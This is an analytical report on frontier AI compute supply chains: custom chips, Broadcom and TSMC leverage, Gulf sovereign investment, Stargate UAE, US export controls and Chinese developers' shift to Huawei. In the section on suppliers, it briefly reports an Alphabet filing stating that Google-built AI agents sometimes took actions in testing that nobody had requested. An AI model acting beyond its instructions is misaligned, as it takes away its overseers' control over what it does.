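Jalapeño would help OpenAI even with training if Nvidia refused to sell it any more chips, because OpenAI could run its finished models on Jalapeño and use the Nvidia chips it already has for training. The 1.3 GW planned for 2027 is roughly two-thirds of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If that supply were available when a dispute began, OpenAI would lose less income each month (L), even without a replacement for Nvidia's training chips.

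The protection is limited for now. In 2026 OpenAI has almost no Jalapeños, and it promised Nvidia exclusivity at the Ohio campus. Its compute needs are also growing so fast that 1.3 GW will cover a much smaller share of them in 2027 than it would have in 2025. For at least the next year, the chip will probably help OpenAI more in negotiating prices than it would if OpenAI broke openly with Nvidia.

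Google's case is different because TPUs already do both kinds of work at full scale. If Nvidia refused to supply Google, Google would lose some cloud customers who want GPUs, but the refusal would barely affect Gemini.

### Broadcom, the foundry and the memory makers

Moving from Nvidia to an in-house chip makes OpenAI dependent on Broadcom for physical design and for the network. OpenAI may also depend on Broadcom for credit. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone set up the financing platform behind Anthropic's $35 billion of TPU leases, which is intended to support more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Broadcom's chief financial officer said on the September call that the company may add modest residual value guarantees. In Ohio, Nvidia is likewise both a supplier and a source of credit support.

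Using this position would be expensive for Broadcom. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company expects to ship about $350 billion of AI chips over two years, enough for about 30 GW. At that rate of nearly $12 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 5 GW in 2028 would be worth about $58 billion, or a quarter of the AI revenue that Broadcom forecasts for the year. If Broadcom refused to deliver finished chips, it would also be left with stock that no other customer could use, because OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño to anyone else. But if it refused before production began, it could use its factory capacity for Google, Anthropic or Meta instead, since Tan says that demand exceeds what Broadcom can supply. In the test of a credible threat, M, the time needed to find another customer, is therefore very long after production and very short before it.

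TSMC is in a stronger position than Broadcom. It makes almost every accelerator that matters to a frontier developer, including Nvidia's, so a developer couldn't get around a refusal by buying a different brand. Redesigning a chip for Samsung or Intel to make would take a year or more, and neither could match TSMC's volume soon. TSMC would also lose little revenue by refusing, because advanced wafers are scarce and other customers would take the freed capacity. By both parts of the test, TSMC could enforce a fairly burdensome condition. A refusal would cut off new chips within months but wouldn't stop current training runs, and the same is true of a refusal by Nvidia.

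TSMC has a different reason for restraint. Its customers compete with one another, and they give it their most valuable designs because they trust it not to take sides. If it refused to make chips for one of them over a disputed question of AI safety, the others might start paying Samsung and Intel to become usable alternatives, and TSMC could lose far more than that customer's orders. A legal duty that applied to every foundry would remove this risk. TSMC has cut off large customers when a government required it, as it did with Huawei in 2020.

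ASML is even harder to replace, but its power is slow and indirect. It sells machines to foundries and has no contract with OpenAI or Google for accelerators. It could limit how many chips the world makes several years from now, but to target one developer it would have to persuade TSMC to refuse to make that developer's chips.

Few companies make the memory, and a shortage has given each of them more power. Tan said that the shortage could delay customers' use of Broadcom's chips, and Broadcom said that its shipments were also limited by the supply of advanced wafers and substrates, the bases on which packages sit. If Samsung refused to supply OpenAI, SK Hynix and Micron would have little memory to spare, so OpenAI would probably wait longer for Jalapeño. Samsung would probably sell the same memory to Nvidia or AMD within weeks.

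None of these companies is known to have asked Google or OpenAI for a safety commitment in return for chips. OpenAI and Broadcom's announced terms cover capacity, networking and dates. On the September call, Broadcom's managers discussed whether customers would have sites and money ready in time. In its October filing, Alphabet did warn investors that AI agents built by Google had sometimes taken actions in testing that nobody had requested, but buyers of its next notes, like OpenAI's lenders, will probably care more about repayment than about safety.

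### AI-assisted chip design and the duration of leverage

Nvidia's leverage lasts as long as it takes a developer to design, make and program an alternative. OpenAI says its own models shortened that time for Jalapeño. It used them to explore possible layouts, speed up checking and shrink the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that using the models this way made the units for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, 10 percent smaller. According to All About Circuits, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the effect on the schedule "was very surprising to us."

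The nine months are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many months its models saved. Shilov (2026) writes in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that a new custom chip usually takes a year and a half to two years, but suggests that Broadcom saved time by reusing circuits from earlier work. OpenAI also spent heavily and hired an experienced team. Google's engineers designed, built and deployed the first TPU in about 15 months, long before AI models could help them, though it was a much simpler chip.

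Faster design also can't remove most of the wait. Jalapeño's team formed in mid-2024, tape-out came about 16 months later, and large volumes should arrive about 25 months after that, around the end of 2027, for a total of 41 months. If AI halved the time before tape-out and changed nothing else, the total would fall by about a fifth, to 33 months. The months after tape-out go to making and testing samples, fixing faults, reserving memory and wafers, and building racks. AI can speed up some of that work, but a wafer still takes months to pass through a factory, and a new factory takes years to build.

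Later generations should follow each other more quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out and the company had begun work on a third. A developer with one chip in production and another in design doesn't have to start from nothing when a supplier refuses to supply it.

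AI may shorten Nvidia's hold more by helping developers move their software than by helping them design chips. Developers have stayed with Nvidia partly because they have years of programs written for its chips, and moving those programs used to take a large team many months. OpenAI's engineers, working with its coding agent Codex, got three unfamiliar models running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. If other developers can do the same, they can move between Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon without designing a chip of their own, and the T of every accelerator seller falls. The effect is largest for existing chips, because a developer can use them as soon as it can get them.

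The same tools could weaken Broadcom. Physical design suits AI well because it is skilled, repetitive work whose results software can check. A developer with good enough models might eventually do it in-house. Broadcom would still have its tested circuits and the production capacity it has reserved through 2028.

AI can't weaken TSMC or the memory makers in the same way, because their advantage lies in factories. If designing a chip becomes cheap, more companies will design one and compete for the same wafers. TSMC could then replace a customer it refused even more easily, so some of the leverage Nvidia loses may pass to TSMC.

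## Gulf funds and Gulf data centers

A developer that designs its own chips still needs money to have them made. Since 2024, state-owned funds in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Saudi Arabia have helped fund OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are also building large data centers for American AI companies. If developers could get enough money and compute in the Gulf, investors and suppliers elsewhere would find it harder to impose safety conditions on them.

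### The funds and their stakes

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded in 2024, has bought shares in all three developers. Its founding partners are Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs MGX and controls G42. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) manages more than $580 billion. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) isn't known to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic directly, but it controls Humain, which builds data centers and has invested in xAI.

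The funds have rarely disclosed what they paid, so the table combines company announcements with press reports. The last column estimates the Gulf investors' share of the round where the available figures allow.

| Developer and date | Size of round | Gulf investors | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | MGX | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | MGX | Under 10 percent |
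| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion paid, up to $20 billion planned | UAE group including MGX | Possibly up to half |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | QIA | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX, QIA | MGX probably under 14 percent |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX, QIA | Probably a few percent |
| xAI, December 2024 | $6 billion | MGX, QIA, funds from Saudi Arabia and Oman | Undisclosed |
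| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain | Humain 15 percent, the others undisclosed |

Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists MGX as a co-leader of OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had already promised $110 billion of that in February. MGX and all the other investors together supplied the remaining $12 billion, about 10 percent.

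The estimates for Anthropic are looser. MGX was one of the co-leaders of its February 2026 round, which seven firms led or co-led. If those seven had supplied all the money in equal parts, MGX would have paid 14 percent. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that $15 billion of its $65 billion round came from cloud companies that had already promised it. The announcement lists 28 financial investors, who would have paid about $1.8 billion each if they had split the other $50 billion evenly. MGX probably paid less than that, because it was not among the ten that led or co-led the round. Darasha reports in *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* that QIA also took part, but Anthropic did not name it among the significant investors.

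By the fall of 2026, Anthropic clearly could have done without the Gulf funds' money. It had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left. Even if Gulf funds had supplied a tenth of the total raised, Anthropic would still have had about $117 billion without them. xAI probably relied on them more, since Humain alone put $3 billion into its last round before the merger with SpaceX.

### OpenAI's round of late 2026

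OpenAI's need for Gulf money grew in the fall of 2026. It had postponed its stock market listing to 2027 at the earliest, citing its focus on AI safety, and needed private money in the meantime. In early October it was offering $30 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI presented the price as fixed and had no lead investor, who would normally negotiate it. MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might invest as much as $10 billion.

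Some investors objected to the price, and within three weeks OpenAI cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). The planned size of the round also fell, to a maximum of $20 billion, according to 信報財經新聞's *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者*, a Hong Kong report, which said the UAE group would be the largest investor, with a commitment in the billions. SoftBank and the American firm Coatue were each discussing only hundreds of millions. The first $11 billion arrived on November 6, but the sources for *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) did not name the backers.

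If the UAE funds put in the full $10 billion, they would supply half of a $20 billion round. Their $10 billion would be small compared with the $665 billion of chip and data center commitments that OpenAI reportedly had in July. But Western investors were not eager to replace the UAE's money. They had already pushed the price down, and the round had shrunk by at least a third.

The price cut also gives a rough idea of how much investors could extract. To raise $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI has to sell shares that would have been worth $22.4 billion at the price it first asked, so the cut costs existing shareholders about $2.4 billion. OpenAI accepted that cost to get the round done, and it might equally have accepted a safety measure that cost $2 billion, such as delaying a model, if investors had asked for one instead of a lower price.

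### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic lost no funding through its early refusal of Saudi money, because the shares for sale belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the proceeds went to FTX's creditors. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for the 2024 sale on national security grounds, CNBC reported at the time. It did not exclude all Gulf investors, and a company linked to Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares.

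In July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED reported the message in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Amodei acknowledged that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it." But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

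His main argument was that other companies were already relying on Gulf governments, so Anthropic would fall behind if it alone refused. He estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He would have preferred that no leading developer rely on Gulf governments.

Amodei also thought a Gulf shareholder with no control over the technology was much less dangerous than large training clusters in the Gulf. He remained opposed to the clusters because an authoritarian government could use hardware on its territory for military power or to pressure democracies. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* summarizes the plan as narrow, purely financial deals that would limit investors' leverage over how Anthropic develops AI.

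He warned in the memo that the prospect of investment in future rounds could still give Gulf governments some soft power, and that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without concessions and refusing any that investors asked for.

Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its principles. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with Anthropic's promise to put safety first. Amodei had expected the charge of hypocrisy and rejected it, arguing that a company can support a rule that binds everyone without following it alone. Anthropic's spokesperson told WIRED that the AI supply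 chain should stay in America, but that people elsewhere should be able to share in AI's benefits.

A more serious objection than hypocrisy is that any developer can say its rivals will take the money anyway, and the same reasoning would justify the next concession, including a training cluster in Abu Dhabi. Amodei's promise to refuse further concessions depends on Anthropic's ability to raise money elsewhere when a Gulf investor asks for one.

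So far Anthropic has had that ability. QIA joined Anthropic's next round two months after the memo. The American firm ICONIQ led that round, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leaders (Anthropic 2025). The company raised $13 billion, after press reports over the summer had put its target at $5 billion and then $10 billion. Anthropic is not known to have agreed to train models in the Gulf. Amodei's memo was therefore right about how leverage would arise, but he seems to have overestimated how much Anthropic needed the money. He could not have been sure of that in July 2025, when Anthropic was far smaller.

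### What a passive shareholder can do

An investor in a private company may get a board seat, the right to send an observer to board meetings, votes on major decisions, or regular financial information. Large investors often also get the right to buy shares in later funding rounds. None of the Gulf funds is known to have a board seat at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

Much larger investors have accepted weak rights too. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes, board seat or board observer, according to Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 cap table, shares outstanding and what to watch*. Rijo found that Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12 percent. Rijo also found that Anthropic's stock market filing includes an investors' rights agreement, which normally covers access to company information and the resale of shares. Anthropic will have five classes of common stock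 but is selling only one to the public, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Even if MGX and QIA hold voting shares, the founders could outvote them on a safety rule.

American law gives foreign funds another reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign deals for threats to national security. It can examine even a small stake in certain technology companies if the investor gets a board seat, a board observer, unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions about the technology. A Gulf fund that asked to inspect OpenAI's safety tests might therefore make its purchase of shares one that CFIUS could block. An American pension fund making the same request would not face this problem. The Gulf fund could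 avoid it by asking OpenAI to publish the results or show them to an American auditor.

Like other investors, a Gulf fund has the most leverage before it pays into the next round, though the shares it already owns make refusing to invest more costly. If MGX held $5 billion of OpenAI shares and its refusal led other investors to value the company 10 percent lower, MGX would lose $500 million on paper.

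The UAE's position with OpenAI is stronger than its shareholder rights alone would suggest, because the two sides are negotiating over several things at once. Dina reported that OpenAI was seeking both investment and more computing capacity from the UAE. Around the same time, Sam Altman appeared with Emirati officials in Abu Dhabi to announce a plan to use OpenAI's technology in the energy industry. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the agreements signed there also covered investment and government use.

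Because the same sheikh chairs MGX and controls the company building OpenAI's Abu Dhabi data center, a dispute over one agreement could affect the others. The UAE could also use this position to make a developer less careful. For example, an Emirati security agency might want a model to help with surveillance that OpenAI's rules forbid. OpenAI could refuse, but the UAE government would also be its investor, customer and landlord. There is no evidence that the UAE has asked for anything like this.

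### Stargate UAE

Amodei's rivals joined Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced it in May 2025 as the start of a 5 GW campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is developing the site. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, Nvidia will supply GB300 systems, and Cisco will supply the network, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*. SoftBank is also a partner.

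The UAE both invests in Stargate and hosts part of it. MGX was one of the first shareholders in the American Stargate company, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the Abu Dhabi cluster and Emirati funding for Stargate sites in the United States as "dual investments."

By mid-November 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that any of the capacity was running. The head of Mubadala had said the first 200 megawatts (MW) would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described it as expected in 2026, and a November 17 press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), said it was "supposed to be live this year." In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the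 full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

Even if it opens on schedule, the first phase would add only about a tenth to the 1.9 GW of computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The partners describe the site mainly as a place to run models for users in the region, though they also mention scientific research. Losing the site would hurt OpenAI's business in the Gulf but would hardly slow its training in Texas.

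The UAE could still quickly interrupt operations at the site. OpenAI and Oracle will control the machines, but Khazna's buildings need power from the country's grid. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), so it can't expand without the government's support. A contract would protect OpenAI less against a foreign state than against an American landlord, since the state can change its own law or cite national security.

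### Missiles and the search for a safer design

War has put Gulf data centers at greater risk of military attack than any of the American sites. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

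The UAE is now revising the plan. Four of Reuters' six sources said that most of the 5 GW would probably be spread across several sites in the country instead of a single campus. Officials have considered air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The first gigawatt is expected to stay where it is, with more protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that it was reviewing details in line with security standards. This may be consistent with the sources' account, since the changes mostly concern later phases.

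Spreading the machines out would make any one attack less damaging but would also make the network less suitable for very large training runs. The huge Gulf training clusters that Amodei fears may therefore become somewhat less likely. The war also makes Gulf compute a poorer substitute for capacity elsewhere, because a developer that moved there to escape an American cloud company's conditions would depend on the UAE's air defenses and probably on the American military.

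### Humain and xAI in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans are larger and further from completion. The Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية reports in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that Humain intends to build more than 6 GW and says it is on schedule despite the war. In September 2026, Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At the $30 billion expected for Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, 6 GW would cost $180 billion, and the initial sum would pay for less than 2 percent of that. Most of the capacity depends on money that Humain has not yet raised or that PIF would have to provide.

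Humain and xAI announced a 500 MW data center in November 2025. It would be xAI's first large site outside the United States, but none of it is known to be in use yet. Humain would be xAI's landlord there, and it became an investor in xAI a few months later. When xAI merged with SpaceX, Humain's $3 billion stake became SpaceX shares worth about a quarter of 1 percent of the combined company. Musk controls SpaceX's votes, so those shares give Humain no real say. The data center might give Humain more leverage, because SpaceX would have to find another 500 MW if Humain refused to deliver. But SpaceX added 300 MW to its own capacity in the summer of 2026 alone, so it could replace the lost capacity within months.

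Humain has also signed agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon. Like G42, it depends on American chips, which gives the US government leverage over both companies.

### What the US government asked for chips

A company such as Nvidia or Microsoft needs an export license from the Commerce Department to ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf. In its application, the company says what it wants to send, who will receive the chips and how they will use them. Other departments, including Defense and State, can review the application. The government may then refuse the license, grant it, or grant it with conditions on both the exporter and the buyer. If the buyer breaks the conditions, the government can block later shipments and prosecute those responsible.

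In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to tighten its rules against passing American technology to others. It also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home, and agreed that American companies would operate most of the computing capacity. Under a preliminary agreement that Reuters reported in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies.

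In October 2025, almost five months after the two presidents announced the deal, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had licensed the first large Nvidia sales under it, after the UAE set out its matching investments. Those chips were for American companies' projects. In November the department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

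The buyers remain dependent because 35,000 GB300s would use only 75 to 90 MW, less than half the power of Stargate UAE's first phase. This estimate is based on xAI's first cluster at Colossus 2, which used about 2.2 kilowatts of computing power per chip, and allows for the GB300's somewhat higher draw. American companies can bring in chips under their own licenses, but the 5 GW plan would need about 2 million chips, and the government can attach new conditions to each batch.

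The US government is in a very strong position by the test used for private suppliers. G42 would need a long time to replace Nvidia's chips, so T is large. The government collects no revenue from the sale, so it would lose little directly by blocking it, although Nvidia could lose income and lobby against the decision. The UAE's main response would be to return to Chinese suppliers, which the condition on Chinese ties was meant to prevent.

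The U.S. government has less control over chips once they have arrived, but it can still stop later shipments of hardware. It also has authority over OpenAI and Oracle, the American companies that will run Stargate UAE. It could order them to stop serving a customer or to move a model's weights out of the country, which would be quicker than waiting for the next license application.

These conditions deal with China, theft and investment. None is known to require OpenAI to test a model before running it in Abu Dhabi, or to report serious incidents there. The government could have asked for this, for example through a license that allowed the chips to run only models a government testing body had examined. But such a license would cover only exported chips, so a developer could avoid the condition by running an untested model in Texas or Ohio.

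Matching investment may even have weakened private leverage. By requiring Emirati money for American data centers, the US government gave developers another source of finance when lenders doubted that OpenAI could pay its bills. A bank that wanted to impose a condition on an American Stargate site would have had to compete with a fund whose government had promised to invest. The US government gained leverage over the UAE, but it also made funding easier to get for companies that a lender might have restrained.

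### Do state funds care less about safety?

The main reason to think so is the kind of government that owns them. Voters cannot remove the rulers of the UAE, Qatar or Saudi Arabia, and local journalists and campaigners have little freedom to criticize a careless investment. These governments also want AI for their own industries, administration and armed forces, so a delay could harm more than their profits. Amodei's worries about hardware in authoritarian countries apply with some force to money too, since a fund's owners may prefer access to the latest model over another month of testing.

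But Western and Japanese investors have done no better in any case where the terms are public. Amazon and Google tied their payments to Anthropic's computing capacity and revenue. Broadcom, which lends Anthropic money for chip rent, charges 9 percent interest on notes issued in normal times and 13 percent on notes issued during a "Breach Period" (the term used in Rijo's account of the contract). On $10 billion of notes issued in such a period, the difference would be $400 million a year. Lenders could promote safety the same way, by treating a skipped safety test as a breach, but none is known to have done so.

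Investors have also shown they can make a developer change how it is governed. Those who joined OpenAI's October 2024 round, including MGX, could reportedly take their money back or renegotiate if OpenAI failed to restructure its for-profit arm within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to a $40 billion round but could cut it to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year. OpenAI completed it that October. Like its American and Japanese partners, MGX wanted a more ordinary company whose profits it could share.

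OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before its restructuring could go ahead. They secured commitments that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent would keep its authority over the company's safety practices, including the power to halt a model's release. The investors, who were supplying tens of billions of dollars, are not known to have asked for anything similar.

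State ownership alone does not seem to explain how a fund behaves. In 2023, Norway's sovereign wealth fund published expectations for responsible AI, which ask company boards to oversee AI risks and explain how their companies use the technology. The fund can vote against directors who ignore these expectations, though it has not made its investment in a frontier developer conditional on a safety standard. Gulf funds could in principle adopt the same policy.

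Unlike most investors in a single AI company, MGX has a reason to favor common safety standards. Because it owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and what used to be xAI, it would lose less from a rule that slowed all three than from one that sent customers from one rival to another. An accident that led governments to restrict the whole industry would hurt all of its holdings. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that MGX's latest fund relied on outside investors for the first time, so MGX also has to consider their returns. There is no public sign that MGX has asked for a common standard.

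Gulf funds would matter most if other investors began to set conditions. A developer that wanted to avoid those conditions could turn to Abu Dhabi or Doha, but the funds there probably couldn't finance it for long. MGX's latest fund closed at $49 billion, about 12 percent of what AI companies raised worldwide in the first half of 2026. The whole fund would cover three-quarters of Anthropic's May round. QIA could add $29 billion by moving 5 percent of its assets. A few such investors could finance one round that others had refused to fund, giving the developer time to find other money. After that, it would need Western investors again unless it could pay for its compute out of sales.

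## Chinese developers and Huawei: building without American suppliers

The US government lets Gulf companies buy advanced chips on conditions, but it has kept the best ones from Chinese developers since October 2022. DeepSeek, Zhipu and their rivals had to look for suppliers outside American control, and the most important is now Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Developers in the earlier cases moved away from suppliers to save money, grow faster or gain independence, whereas the Chinese developers had to do so because the US government made a willing supplier stop selling to them.

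### American controls and Beijing's limits

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses, which it would normally refuse, to export chips above certain speeds to China. These included Nvidia's A100 and H100, and related rules covered the equipment for making such chips. The controls also applied to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Chinese company couldn't design an equally fast accelerator and have TSMC manufacture it. Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, until new rules blocked it in October 2023. In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

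These rules made Chinese developers dependent on American approval for advanced chips. No Chinese company made comparable chips in large numbers in 2022, so a developer would have needed years to replace Nvidia. Nvidia wanted to make the sales, but the American government had the power to refuse them.

The U.S. government has since relaxed the rules for one older chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell, if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. A January 2026 rule allowed licenses case by case and capped shipments at half the volume sold to American customers. Blackwell chips still need a license, and there are no reports of one being granted for China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, has pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's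 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The Chinese government then became the obstacle. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (quoted in AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, Beijing let the first chips in under import licenses granted case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received them, but each company has to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Most must stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

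Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, fewer than the reported allowance for a single company.

Beijing is limiting imports and accepting a shortage of compute now so that it will depend less on the United States later. Emerson expected a weaker party to respond to pressure this way.

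### DeepSeek's move toward Huawei

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, has moved its inference to Huawei's Ascend accelerators faster than its training:

| Model | Chips used for training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | DeepSeek's disclosure |
| R2, planned for 2025 | Ascend, then Nvidia | Press report of a failed attempt |
| V4-Flash, April 2026 | Probably Nvidia Blackwell, with some work on Ascend | Traces in the weights; Huawei's statement |
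| V4-Pro, April 2026 | Probably Nvidia Blackwell | Traces in the weights |
| V5, expected in 2027 | Ascend 950 | Press reports of a plan |

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Technical problems persisted even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and they delayed a launch planned for May. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

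Reports conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of the training of the smaller version, V4-Flash. The article adds that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes testing a method for speeding up the model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

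The best evidence comes from the published weights. A developer starts training by filling a model with random numbers, which depend partly on the chip that generates them. Faint traces of these numbers survive in the finished weights. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue searched for the chip types and starting settings that would reproduce these traces. V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300.

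The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so he expected chance matches as strong as about 8 standard deviations. The main evidence for the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The traces identify only the chip that generated the starting numbers. DeepSeek could have begun on Blackwell and done later work on Ascend, which would be consistent with Huawei's statement about V4-Flash. The traces also can't show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

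DeepSeek's use of Ascend for inference is much better documented. In December 2026 it published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other teams have also used Ascend for post-training, the shorter stage that refines a model after pre-training on trillions of tokens. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the DeepSeek-V4 family on a cluster of Ascend chips. The Shenzhen government said that a team had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, as James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Pre-training is harder because many more chips have to work together for months.

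DeepSeek reportedly plans to try training on Huawei chips again with its V5 model, using the Ascend 950 as the core hardware (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). A Chinese newspaper quoted industry sources describing the plan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei's training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, The Information reported in *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

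Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the two companies need each other because Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*).

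### Zhipu's claim and Meituan's stronger one

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, says it trained a model entirely on Huawei hardware, but that model generates images. TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China’s First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) reported in January that Zhipu used Ascend servers and Huawei's software for every stage of GLM-Image, from preparing data to training.

A month later Zhipu released GLM-5, a much larger language model. An article titled *GLM-5* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face cited Reuters for the claim that Zhipu had trained the model entirely on Ascend. Zhipu's technical report, also titled *GLM-5* (2026), does not support this. Its section on training infrastructure names no chipmaker, and its section on seven Chinese chip platforms covers only running the finished model. The report also describes trying code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming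 platform, during reinforcement learning, a part of post-training. This suggests that the developers used at least some Nvidia chips. DePue found that the newest Zhipu model he could read had started on Hopper. The claim may come from confusing GLM-5 with GLM-Image.

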